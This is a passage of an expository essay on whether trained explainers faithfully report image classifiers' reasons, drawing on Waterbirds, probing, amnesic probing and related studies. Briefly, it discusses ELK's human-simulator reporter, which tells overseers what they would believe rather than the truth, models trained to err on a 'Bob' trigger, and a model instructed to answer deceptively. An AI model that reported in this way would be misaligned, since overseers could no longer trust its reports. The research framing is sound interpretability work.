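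The difference is in the last layer's weights, which are 2 and 0 in A, and 0 and 2 in B. Multiplying each weight by its activation gives each cue's contribution. In A, the beak contributes 2 and the water contributes 0, and in B the values are reversed. TEXTER, a system by Yamauchi and colleagues, estimates contributions of this kind before it searches for words.

A and B also give the same output whenever the two cues agree. If the cues agreed in every photograph in a collection, the classifiers would have the same accuracy and the same activations throughout, and no analysis of those photographs could tell A from B without the weights.

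### Real bird classifiers that differ only in the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, produced something close to A and B using the Waterbirds images. They trained a ResNet in the standard way, then replaced its last layer and trained only the new layer on a small set of images with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background. For any photograph, the old and new classifiers therefore have identical activations in every layer before the last.

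Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Mean accuracy, weighted towards combinations common in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The old classifier had relied heavily on the background, while the new one relied mainly on the bird.

The features for recognising birds had been there from the start. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on images in which the background always matched the bird. On the ordinary test images, it scored only 38.4% in the worst combination of bird and background. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94%, almost as much as the 95.5% scored by a network trained only on birds against grey. They conclude that the problem is mainly in the last layer's weights on the features, and much less in the features themselves. They also found that the logits for a Waterbirds image are approximately the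 sum of the logits for its bird and the logits for its background. The formulas for A and B therefore simplify these classifiers without misrepresenting them.

An explainer that read only the features below the last layer would receive the same vector for the grebe from the old classifier and the new one, so it would have to explain both decisions the same way. InterpNET also reads the output probabilities, which would probably differ a little between the two. But a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.99 isn't enough to identify which cue made the difference.

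Retraining did not completely change the classifier's reasons. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) repeated the experiment and raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 72.9% to 92.6%. In a second test, on photographs of skin lesions, the retrained classifier still relied partly on an irrelevant cue.

### Whether an explainer could learn the weights

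An explainer that works for only one classifier may not need to receive that classifier's weights. Barratt trains a new explainer for each classifier, and the explainer's own weights could encode how that classifier decides. An explainer for A could learn that A always follows the beak, and would then write "because of the beak" for the input (1, 1), while an explainer for B could learn to write "because of the water" for the same input. Both explanations would be right, although the two explainers receive the same numbers.

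This requires a training signal that differs between A and B. Sentences that people wrote about the photographs do not provide one, because the target sentence for the grebe is the same whichever classifier labelled it. Including photographs with mismatched cues in the training set does not help either. A and B have different output probabilities on the input (1, 0), so their explainers receive different numbers. But the target sentences are still the same, so training never rewards the explainers for writing different things.

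In the versions of InterpNET that read all the activations, r(x) includes the classifier's input, f₁, and the classifier calculates everything else in r(x) from f₁, so the rest of the vector adds no information. The lowest explanation loss that any explainer could reach is therefore the same for every classifier that uses these features, even one with random weights. An explainer that reached it would give the same probabilities to the same sentences for all of them. Real explainers have limited size and training data and do not reach this minimum, so the hidden layers may well help them by putting the information into a form that is easier to use. That would make human sentences easier to predict without making the explainer's sentences more faithful.

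A suitable training signal would depend on what the classifier does. For example, researchers could apply Wang and Lu's removal test to the water in each training photograph and use "because of the water" as a target only when the classifier's score falls. Removing the water from the grebe photograph would lower B's score but not A's, so the two explainers would have different targets and could learn the difference.

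A similar condition applies to last-layer retraining. Earlier work had reported improvements even when researchers retrained the last layer on images with the same imbalance as the original training set, which was puzzling. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that the benefit came mainly from a better balance between the combinations of label and misleading cue, and that retraining brought no improvement when the balance was the same as in the original training. A last layer needs enough examples in which the bird and the background point to different labels to learn to rely on the bird, and an explainer would need such examples to learn which of the two a classifier relies on.

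Even then, A and B are unusually easy to learn because each gives its cue the same importance in every photograph, so one fixed sentence is enough. In a deeper network, the beak's effect can depend on the rest of the image because ReLU switches units on and off. The explainer would have to learn much of the classifier's later computation to know when the beak mattered.

### The network that InterpNET never reads

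Besides the last layer's weights, r(x) leaves out the intermediate activations of the large convolutional network that computes the 8,192 features. Such a network applies the same small pattern detectors all over a picture.

Much of the recognition of a bird seems to happen in that network. *Compact Bilinear Pooling* reached a 16.0% error rate with a single linear layer on top of features of this kind, and Barratt's classifiers, which add one to three hidden layers, all made more errors. The added layers do not appear to contribute much, because a weighted sum of the features already separates most of the species. An explanation of Barratt's small network can at best show how the label follows from the features, not how the photograph led to them or whether a given feature responded to the bird or to its surroundings.

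The features themselves offer limited help. The convolutional network computes 512 numbers for each location in the image, but bilinear pooling sums their products over all locations, so rearranging the locations would not change the result. Some spatial information survives because each location's numbers already reflect the area around it, but the sum does not record where in the picture a pattern occurred. Compression then mixes the products. In Tensor Sketch, the more accurate of the two compression methods on the bird images, each of the 8,192 final numbers combines an average of 32 of the roughly 262,000 products, adding some and subtracting others, so a high value has no obvious meaning.

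To extend the two-classifier example, suppose that an earlier network, which the explainer does not read, supplies h₁ and h₂. In classifier A, this network puts the beak in h₁ and the water in h₂. In a new classifier, C, it swaps them. C has the same last layer as A, with a logit of 2·h₁ − 1. For the grebe on the lake, C has the same hidden values and output as A, but it decides by the water. An explainer given the hidden values, the output and the last-layer weights could not tell A from C without the earlier layers or an experiment on the photograph.

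*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves results of this kind for small networks of noisy on-off units. It compares a network whose units feed back into one another with a simple chain that has the same relation between input and output. An experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output can't tell the two apart, however many trials they run. If the experimenter also records one unit inside the network, about 17 trials are enough to tell them apart with odds of 20 to 1.

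Recording only some of a network's units can reveal almost nothing about how strongly the units depend on one another. He and colleagues measured this dependence using integrated information, a quantity from a theory of consciousness that they chose as a hard test case. With one of four units unrecorded, networks with anywhere from 0 to 1.13 bits of integrated information could produce identical recordings, where the maximum for a four-unit network is 1.21 bits. More data of the same kind would not help. In a five-unit example with two unrecorded units, recordings of any length revealed only the product of the two units' reliabilities, but setting one of those units directly was enough to tell the possible networks apart.

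The proofs show that an explainer that does not read part of a network can miss large differences in how the network works, and that intervening on a network can reveal things that recording alone does not. These networks are tiny, however, and the proofs do not show that any particular InterpNET sentence is wrong.

### The case that networks contain explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic. They think the reason for a prediction is in the network's internal mechanisms and that researchers can extract it, and they reject the picture of a network as an oracle that gives answers without reasons. They call the ideal account of these mechanisms the "ur-explanation" and describe it as a series of computations over representations the network has learned.

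This is compatible with the example of A and B. Ayonrinde and Jaburi locate the explanation in the network's computations, outputs and activations together. The computations include the weights, so A and B have different ur-explanations even where their activations are identical. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view supports the idea that there is an explanation to extract, but it does not imply that r(x) is enough to extract it.

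Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main argument adapts a well-known one from the philosophy of science. Scientific theories make so many successful predictions that it would be a miracle if they were far from the truth. Neural networks also predict well on cases outside their training data, so their representations and computations probably correspond, at least roughly, to real structure in the world. Ayonrinde and Jaburi then apply the same reasoning to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation predicts the activations in every layer, and interventions confirm that those activations represent what the researchers claim, it would be a miracle if the explanation did not resemble the network's real mechanism.

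The experiments on Waterbirds partly support this, since even the network trained only on matching backgrounds had learned a good deal about birds. But we can't tell from a classifier's success which structure in the world its decision depended on. A classifier that relies on water, which is also a real feature of the world, will be right about most photographs of waterbirds.

The part of the argument about interventions is therefore essential, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of a faithful explanation shows. They call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the activations it predicts in each layer match the network's own over some set of inputs. Suppose a false explanation says that A copies both cues and then decides by the water. If the beak and the background match in every photograph, this explanation predicts A's activations perfectly in every layer, including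 the output. It fails only on photographs where the cues disagree, or when an experimenter changes one of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would have grounds to reject it because they also require explanations to be causal. InterpNET's training has no comparable requirement.

They also argue that each network has only one ur-explanation, which is harder to reconcile with the evidence. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports a search of a small network for circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. The researchers found many perfect circuits, and more than one valid interpretation of any given circuit. They also tested two candidate algorithms and found perfect implementations of both in the same network. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), findings in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters suggest that the problem is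 not limited to toy networks.

An explainer may not need a unique explanation, though. He et al. used interventions to confirm 220 of 223 claims about circuits in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. A typical claim is that some set of at most two or three components carries the answer, which can be true even if several sets do. The explanation "because there is water behind it" is similarly limited. An experimenter can check it by changing the water, without first having a complete account of the classifier.

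Whether the reason can be put into words is a separate question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a complete record of the computation is always available as an explanation, since it proves that this input leads to this output. It is seldom a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. A shorter explanation has to use concepts that people understand, and a network's computation might depend on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which people could not grasp even with help. Their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" holds that people can understand everything important about how such a system behaves, or, in a weaker form, most of it. They present this as a conjecture, without arguing for it, and accept that interpretability research would face insurmountable obstacles if even the weaker form were false.

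Bird classifiers do not obviously need alien concepts, but the units inside image classifiers do not always match simple words. In the skin-lesion classifier that Le and colleagues examined, the misleading cue was a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, which appeared in nearly half of the photographs of harmless lesions and in none of the photographs of cancerous ones. Some units responded only to the patch and others only to the lesion. A third group responded to the lesion when it was alone but switched to the patch when there was one. Le and colleagues inferred this from maps of where each unit was active, and they caution that such maps may be inaccurate. If the maps are right, "responds to the lesion" would describe the third group correctly only in photographs without a patch. "Responds to the lesion unless there is a patch" would be correct and still easy to understand, but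 an explainer would have to learn to include the condition.

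## What matching human descriptions shows about the classifier's reasoning

Barratt supports the assumption with text scores, which compare the explainer's sentences with ones written by workers whom Reed and colleagues hired. The workers never saw the classifier or its decisions. An explainer with a perfect score would have learned to write what those workers wrote, and it could do that whether the classifier relied on the beak, the water or a copyright tag.

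Better reference sentences would still not show what the network relied on. *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark of human-written explanations, gives the example of a picture with the question "Is the girl happy?" The answer "yes" could be right because she is smiling or because her team just scored. Automatic scores handle such alternatives poorly, so *e-ViL* treats human ratings as the standard. Raters can confirm that both reasons fit the picture, but they can't tell which one the network relied on, if either.

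Scores for matching human descriptions could still be indirect evidence of how the classifier reasons. If explainers match those descriptions better when given the classifier's activations, the activations must be contributing something. Whether the scores are evidence of the classifier's reasoning depends on what that contribution is.

### What the score differences show

Barratt's best version, which reads a classifier with two hidden layers, scored 37.9 on METEOR, compared with 32.2 for the captioning version. The version that reads only the 200 class probabilities scored 35.0, so an explainer could get about half of the best version's lead over captioning without reading any hidden layer. The share is similar on BLEU and CIDEr.

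Class probabilities show which species the classifier favours but very little about how it recognised the species. If another classifier recognised every species by its usual habitat but produced the same probabilities, the explainer would write the same sentences about crowns and bellies. For example, Hendricks and colleagues' label-only system mentioned "a red spot on its head" for every Downy Woodpecker, including one with no red spot in its photograph.

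The other half of the lead might come from the hidden layers, or from combining the species with details of the individual bird, since the versions that read hidden layers also receive the input features and class probabilities. Testing an explainer with only those two inputs would separate the possibilities, but Barratt doesn't report doing so. The 2016 results offer some support for the hidden layers as the source, because adding the species to the image features raised METEOR by only 0.4 points. The comparison is loose because Hendricks and colleagues encoded the species differently and their explainer didn't receive the probabilities of other species.

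Barratt also reports no repeated training runs, so we don't know how much the scores would vary by chance. The version with three hidden layers scored 31.7, half a point below the captioner, although it received everything the captioner did and could have matched its score by ignoring the extra activations. The shortfall must therefore come from training or from the score itself. Either could also explain the 1.1-point gap between the probabilities-only version and the version with one hidden layer.

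The example sentences are also inconclusive. For a photograph of a Tree Sparrow, the captioner wrote "this bird has a brown crown, brown primaries, and a brown belly", where primaries are the long outer feathers of the wing. The probabilities-only version and the version with three hidden layers wrote the same sentence. The captioner had no access to the classifier's decision, so the wording alone doesn't show that the sentence explains that decision. The other two versions described the sparrow's belly as white.

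Adult Ivory Gulls are all white, but for an Ivory Gull, the version with one hidden layer mentioned black wings and the best-scoring version mentioned grey ones. The explainers may have generated these details with no basis in the classifiers' activations. Or the classifiers may have responded to a shadow on the wings as if it were grey plumage, in which case the sentence would accurately describe an error. The text scores would be lower in either case.

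### Why activations add no information to the input

It may seem puzzling that reading the classifier helps at all. The classifier computes its activations from x, which the captioner already has. According to the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, no computation on x can increase the information it carries about something else:

I(E; t(x)) ≤ I(E; x)

Here E is the human-written sentence, t is any computation, and I is mutual information. Tishby and Zaslavsky apply the same theorem from each layer of a network to the next. The two sides are equal for InterpNET's full vector r(x), because it includes x.

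That leaves two possible sources for the gain. The hidden layers may make the information in x easier for the explainer to extract. The explainer may also benefit from the species labels, which influenced the classifier's weights during training. Mutual information describes an ideal observer who already knows how photographs and sentences are related, whereas a real explainer has to learn this from a limited number of examples. If the class probabilities identify a Tree Sparrow, the explainer can draw on all its training sentences about Tree Sparrows.

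The captioner also had some help from labels, since its 8,192 features come from a network trained on the same species. Barratt's "input only" version therefore also uses a bird classifier's activations, taken from a slightly earlier point, so every version in the comparison depends on such activations.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give an exact meaning to "easier to extract". They use the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For anyone else it is useless. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set V of predictors that the observer is able to use:

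H_V(E | x) = the lowest average of −log f(E | x) over all predictors f in V

I_V(x → E) = H_V(E) − H_V(E | x)

Usable information is H_V(E) − H_V(E | x), where H_V(E) is the lowest average penalty that a predictor in V can achieve without seeing x, and H_V(E | x) is the lowest it can achieve when it sees x. When V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller V, a computation such as decryption can increase usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because the computation makes existing information more usable without adding any.

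A hidden unit can have this effect. Suppose b₁ is 1 if a bird's belly is dark, b₂ is 1 if its wings are dark, and all four combinations are equally common. Annotators write "contrasting" when exactly one of the two is dark. Let V contain only linear predictors, which add up weighted inputs and convert the total into a probability. Given b₁ and b₂, the best of them can do no better than assign "contrasting" a probability of 0.5 every time, so the usable information is 0 bits. Now add a hidden unit:

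h = relu(b₁ + b₂ − 1)

This unit, h, is 1 only when both the belly and the wings are dark. The sum b₁ + b₂ − 2h is then 1 whenever the annotators write "contrasting" and 0 otherwise, so a linear predictor that also receives h can get arbitrarily close to certainty. Adding h raises the usable information to 1 bit but doesn't change the mutual information, which was already 1 bit.

In Barratt's experiment, V would be the set of LSTM explainers and the penalty would be the explanation loss, L_E. Barratt reports text scores for the test photographs instead of L_E, so readers can't calculate the usable information from the paper. However, the higher scores suggest that the classifier's layers increased the usable information.

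Because Barratt stopped the gradient at r(x), the human sentences never influenced the classifier. If its layers made those sentences easier to predict, they did so as a by-product of learning to tell species apart. The features the classifier uses to separate two gulls are probably related to the ones people mention. The scores can therefore be read more favourably, as moderate evidence that the classifier computes things that correspond to people's descriptions of birds.

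Matches with human descriptions are much weaker evidence about the classifier's reasons. In the small example, h gives the explainer 1 bit of usable information whether the classifier's last layer multiplies h by 2 or by 0. If the weight is 0, h has no effect on any decision.

Even the narrower claim about what the hidden layers contribute needs a suitable baseline. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on a baseline together with the activations of interest and another on the baseline alone, then subtract the second score from the first. Barratt's comparison with the captioner has this form, but it adds the hidden layers and the class probabilities at the same time. To isolate the hidden layer, the baseline should include the probabilities:

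contribution of f₂ = score with [f₁, f₂, f₃] − score with [f₁, f₃]

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Hewitt and colleagues probed RoBERTa, a language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. When they subtracted the input layer's score from each later layer's score, the information seemed to fade in the later layers. When they included the input layer in both the baseline probe and the later-layer probe, they found that only the information already available from the input faded, while the rest persisted much deeper into the network.

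### A reporter that learns to imitate people

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a more general version of the problem. They imagine an AI system, the SmartVault, guarding a diamond. One of its parts, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Some sequences would tamper with the camera so that it still showed the diamond on its pedestal after a thief had taken the diamond. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering.

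The developers add a reporter, a second output that shares most of the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases that people can answer confidently, and hope it will also answer correctly when people would be fooled.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor represents into terms that people use. If the predictor represents what is at each position in space, for example, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and answers accordingly. A "human simulator" uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. After the tampering, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

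Both reporters give the right answer in every training case, so they have the same loss, and it isn't obvious which one training would find. If the labelers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistakes.

An InterpNET explainer is in a similar position to the reporter. It could work out from f₁ what the bird looks like and then write what a worker would have written.

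InterpNET's training is worse in one respect than training on people's answers about the diamond. Those answers are true in the simple cases, so a direct translator gets a perfect score there. The bird sentences don't explain why the classifier chose its label. The workers were also told to leave out the background, so an explainer that wrote "because there is water behind it" whenever the classifier relied on the water would have a higher loss than one that described the bill, and training therefore discourages the faithful explanation.

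Even a perfect direct translator would not be enough to explain a classifier's decisions. Christiano and colleagues want to know what a model represents about the world. A translator could tell them that the activations represent water without revealing whether that representation affected the label.

It is also hard to reward the right kind of reporter. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, because a direct translator, unlike a human simulator, distinguishes between situations that look the same on camera. However, a reporter that randomises its answers could also earn the reward. Similarly, an explainer whose sentences change with the classifier's activations isn't necessarily reporting what those activations represent.

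The argument establishes only that training may produce a human simulator. Simpler decoders provide some encouraging evidence. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained language models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially on the middle layers, usually still recovered the correct answer when the model's output was wrong. However, those probes learned from questions with known answers, and Barratt's training data contains no known answers about why the classifier chose a label.

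### Explainers trained on people's reasons

Later explainers learned from sentences that people had written as explanations. One collection, VQA-X, has about 33,000 questions about images, with answers and explanations. This removes one objection to the bird sentences, that nobody had written them as explanations. But the VQA-X annotators were explaining why the answer was right, not why a particular network gave it.

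In *NLX-GPT*, Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022) criticised earlier systems for answering with one network and explaining with another, which they thought disconnected the explanation from the reasoning. In their system, a single language model reads the image features and writes the answer and explanation as one text, such as "yes because the ground is wet and people are using umbrellas". They argued that this ties the explanation to the reasoning behind the answer.

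Sharing a network makes a connection between the answer and the explanation possible, but the training doesn't require one. The loss is again the cross-entropy on human text, which doesn't depend on whether the words after "because" describe what produced the words before it. The model could learn to answer from one cue and then write the reason a person would most likely give.

Scores for similarity to human-written text are a poor check on whether an explanation reflects the classifier's reasoning. On e-SNLI-VE, where a model judges whether a sentence follows from a picture, Sammani and colleagues list a METEOR score of 18.7 for a baseline that explains without the image and 18.8 for their own system. The gap was larger on VQA-X, where the baseline scored 18.6 and their system scored 23.1.

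Sammani and colleagues recognised that such scores can reward generic sentences and proposed two further tests. The first gives a separate language model the question and the explanation and measures how often it predicts the answer. On VQA-X, the model was correct 77.8% of the time with NLX-GPT's explanations and 86.4% with human ones. The second keeps the question fixed and checks whether the explanation changes with the image. These tests can expose vague or repetitive explanations, but an explanation can pass both by describing the picture well.

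Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested NLX-GPT and two similar systems on images with the colour removed. They selected questions that a system answered correctly from a colour image but incorrectly from a greyscale copy. NLX-GPT answered that the season in a greyscale summer scene was "fall", "because the trees are green and the grass is dry", although the image it received contained no green. Sieker and colleagues suggest that such systems guess colours from the question or the context.

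They also measured how closely the explanations resembled human ones, using BERTScore, which compares meaning as well as wording. For NLX-GPT on VQA-X, the score was 0.72 on colour images and 0.72 on greyscale ones. On a second dataset, of artificial scenes, it fell from 0.76 to 0.74. The similarity scores hardly changed, even though all the greyscale answers were wrong and the systems no longer had access to colour.

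People noticed that something was wrong, but the explanations didn't help them find out what. Sieker and colleagues showed 160 participants the original colour images with the systems' answers, and half also saw explanations. When NLX-GPT answered VQA-X questions from greyscale images, participants rated its ability to recognise colours at an average of 1.73 out of 5 without explanations and 2.36 with them.

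*Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek, 2024) also tested explanations against a classifier's internals. People read an explanation of a ResNet's decision and chose up to five units from a list describing what each unit detects. The researchers then switched those units off. The label changed for 19% of images when people had read NLX-GPT's explanations, and for 20% when they had read an ordinary captioning system's sentences.

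Explanations from their own system changed the label for 66%. This system estimates which ten units contributed most to a decision, then uses GPT-4 to turn short descriptions of those units into a paragraph. The test favours this system, since its paragraphs use the same unit descriptions that people chose from. The test is also somewhat unfair to NLX-GPT, whose explanations accompany its own answers. But neither point puts NLX-GPT at a disadvantage against the captioning system, and NLX-GPT did no better than that system.

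Sammani and Deligiannis, two of NLX-GPT's creators, have since become more critical of the approach. In *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024), they argue that any interpretability technique based on training is unfaithful to the model, and that trained explainers are closer to captioning systems. Their alternative for CLIP, an image-and-text model, requires no training and matches parts of an image to phrases from a fixed list.

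Their diagnosis fits the evidence about NLX-GPT, but the general claim seems too strong. Training makes an explainer reproduce its targets, so where the targets come from matters more than whether the explainer was trained. Targets from human annotators teach it what people would say. If researchers derived the targets from interventions on the classifier, the same training method would reward statements about what the classifier used.

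### Experiments that would separate the readings

An explainer could get Barratt's scores by reporting the classifier's reasons, by describing the bird, or by mainly repeating what people say about the species. Four experiments would help distinguish these possibilities, ideally with several training runs for each version.

Researchers could shuffle the activations, giving a trained explainer the correct input features and class probabilities but the hidden-layer activations from another photograph of the same species. If the explainer's sentences and their scores stayed about the same, the activations would have contributed little beyond the species. If the sentences and scores got worse, the explainer must have been using something in the activations that was specific to the original photograph, but the classifier may not have used it.

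In an untrained classifier, the hidden layers keep their random starting weights, and only the explainer is trained. This classifier has no learned reasons for the explainer to describe, but its random layers can still make some information easier to extract. A trained classifier's advantage over this one would be better evidence of learned features than its advantage over the captioner. A complete version of the experiment would also replace the trained network that supplies the 8,192 features.

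Researchers would train one classifier on photographs whose backgrounds reveal the label and another on photographs whose backgrounds do not. They would then edit the backgrounds to confirm that only the first classifier relies on them. Each classifier would have its own explainer. The important test photographs are those that both classifiers label correctly, because faithful explainers should give different reasons for the same label.

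A fair test would need some target sentences that mention backgrounds, because an explainer is unlikely to give "forest" as a reason if none of its training sentences do. Even then, InterpNET's method would probably fail, as it would with classifiers A and B, because both explainers would learn from the same human sentences.

Barratt's best-scoring version mislabels 21% of the test photographs, but the paper doesn't separately analyze the explanations for those photographs. Later work often leaves such cases out on purpose. Sammani and colleagues report "filtered" scores that count only explanations of correct answers. *Few-Shot Out-of-Domain Transfer Learning of Natural Language Explanations in a Label-Abundant Setup* (2021) does the same, on the grounds that a model is not expected to support a wrong label with a correct explanation. That makes sense if an explanation has to justify the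 label. But an explanation of why the model chose a label can be correct even when the label is wrong, and a developer would particularly want to read it in that case.

Suppose a classifier labels a Cliff Swallow "Painted Bunting". The explainer might describe the swallow, list a typical bunting's colours, or name whatever in the photograph made the classifier favour the bunting. The text scores would favour a description of the swallow, because the reference sentences describe the swallow. When the system built by Hendricks and colleagues received this wrong label, it gave the swallow a bunting's colours. It did better with a Baltimore Oriole, mentioning red and yellow, which are close to the oriole's real orange, so it seems to draw on both the label and the image. To test whether a sentence explains the error, researchers would have to remove the feature it names from the photograph and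 see whether the score for "Painted Bunting" falls.

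## Information the classifier stores but does not use

The arithmetic of a last layer shows how easily a classifier can store information that it does not use. Suppose a network's final hidden layer has 512 units, and the network has to choose between "waterbird" and "landbird". Its choice depends only on the difference between the two scores:

score("waterbird") − score("landbird") = (w₁ − w₂)·h + c

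Here h is the list of 512 activations, w₁ and w₂ are the weights for the two labels, and c is a constant. The difference is a single weighted sum, so the activations can vary in 511 other independent directions without affecting the decision. The classifier's training doesn't penalise storing information in those directions, and a decoder trained on the same activations can read any of them.

Kirichenko and colleagues, for example, trained a Waterbirds network only on birds against matching backgrounds. It learned to recognise birds, but when the bird and background disagreed, its label mostly followed the background. An explainer that described the bird's bill would have been reporting information that the network had stored but that often did not decide the label.

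### What a probe's accuracy shows

Researchers usually train a probe to find out what activations store. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes on the 2018 language model ELMo. Their linear probe takes the activation vector h for one word and computes softmax(Ah + b) to assign a probability to each of 45 parts of speech. Training adjusts A and b but not ELMo. The probe identified the part of speech of 97.2% of words.

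That figure may reflect what the probe learned as well as what ELMo had represented. If the activations merely identify the word, a probe with enough weights can memorise that "cat" is a noun and "the" is an article. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

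selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because it did almost as well on random tags.

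Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer, which helps it to memorise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need a baseline but criticises the control task used to measure selectivity. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible solution to the task is to memorise each word's tag. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a standard check on probes.

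A similar control would be useful for explainers, which are usually much larger than these probes. Researchers could assign each bird species a randomly chosen sentence and measure how well an explainer learns to reproduce it from the activations. A high score would suggest that the explainer could achieve much of its ordinary performance by recognising the species and recalling a sentence.

Even a highly selective probe shows only that the activations contain the information. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on a language model's final layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of the trials where the model had answered incorrectly, 37 times the rate expected by chance. An explainer that read the same information could report the correct answer as the model's conclusion, even though the model gave a different answer.

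The same problem affects audits of image classifiers. *ICON decomposition* (2026), which looks for shortcuts such as a patient's sex or an artefact of the imaging equipment, warns that measuring importance by probe accuracy produces false positives. A probe may also have learned something other than its intended concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that existing methods often produce such probes on a widely used image network. A probe for "water", for example, might respond to large areas of blue.

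### Removing a property and watching the output

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) adapts probes to test whether a model uses a property. The method removes the property from the activations, runs the rest of the model, and measures how much the output changes.

To remove a property, they first train a linear probe to predict it. Suppose the probe relies on the weighted sum w·h. The following step deletes the part of h that lies along w:

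h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

Now w·h′ is 0 for every input, so that probe can no longer tell inputs apart. But the same information may also be stored in another direction, so Elazar and colleagues train a new probe, delete its direction too, and repeat until a linear probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

Deleting directions can harm a model regardless of what information they contained. Elazar and colleagues therefore delete the same number of random directions as a control. In a second control, they give the model the correct value of the deleted property and retrain its output layer. If performance then recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the damage.

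They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. The table shows four of the six properties they tested. In this version of the experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, which is why its accuracy starts so high.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | BERT's word prediction before removal | After removal | After removing random directions |
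|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe identified the start of a phrase far more often than chance, yet deleting that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Deleting part-of-speech information reduced it by about 32 points. Across all six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with importance for prediction, although six is a small sample. When BERT could not see the word it was predicting, deleting phrase-boundary information lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, so that information may have mattered slightly in that setting.

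BERT may also have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues point out. The test can only show that the computation after a given layer doesn't depend on a property, so an explanation that mentions the property could still be right about the network as a whole.

Their rather crude deletion method removed 264 of BERT's 768 directions to delete the 12 parts of speech, and 738 to delete grammatical relations. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They found that deleting grammatical relations this way did less damage than deleting the same number of random directions, so the damage does not show that BERT uses grammatical relations.

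Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried two more precise methods. One, mean projection, deletes a single direction per class, from the average activation of all the other classes to the average activation of that class. Deleting the directions for the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 86.9%, while deleting 12 random directions left it at 94.1%. BERT does seem to use parts of speech, but much of the original 32-point drop probably came from deleting other information along with them. They did not retest phrase boundaries, partly because the original data were unavailable.

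A probe may also combine information the model uses with information it does not use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that uses the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model, to predict whether a statement is true. Researchers had told the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. Tiwari and colleagues decomposed the probe using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of relatively few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. This dictionary had 16,384 features.

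They ranked the features by how strongly the probe weighted them, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Deleting sets of these shared features changed 13% to 27% of the model's answers, while deleting features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. The difference was smaller when they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other half, where deleting shared features changed 12.2% of answers and deleting probe-only features changed 8.5%. The model therefore made some use of the probe-only features, but a reader who took the probe's weights as the model's reasons would have been wrong about most of them.

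### Findings in untrained networks

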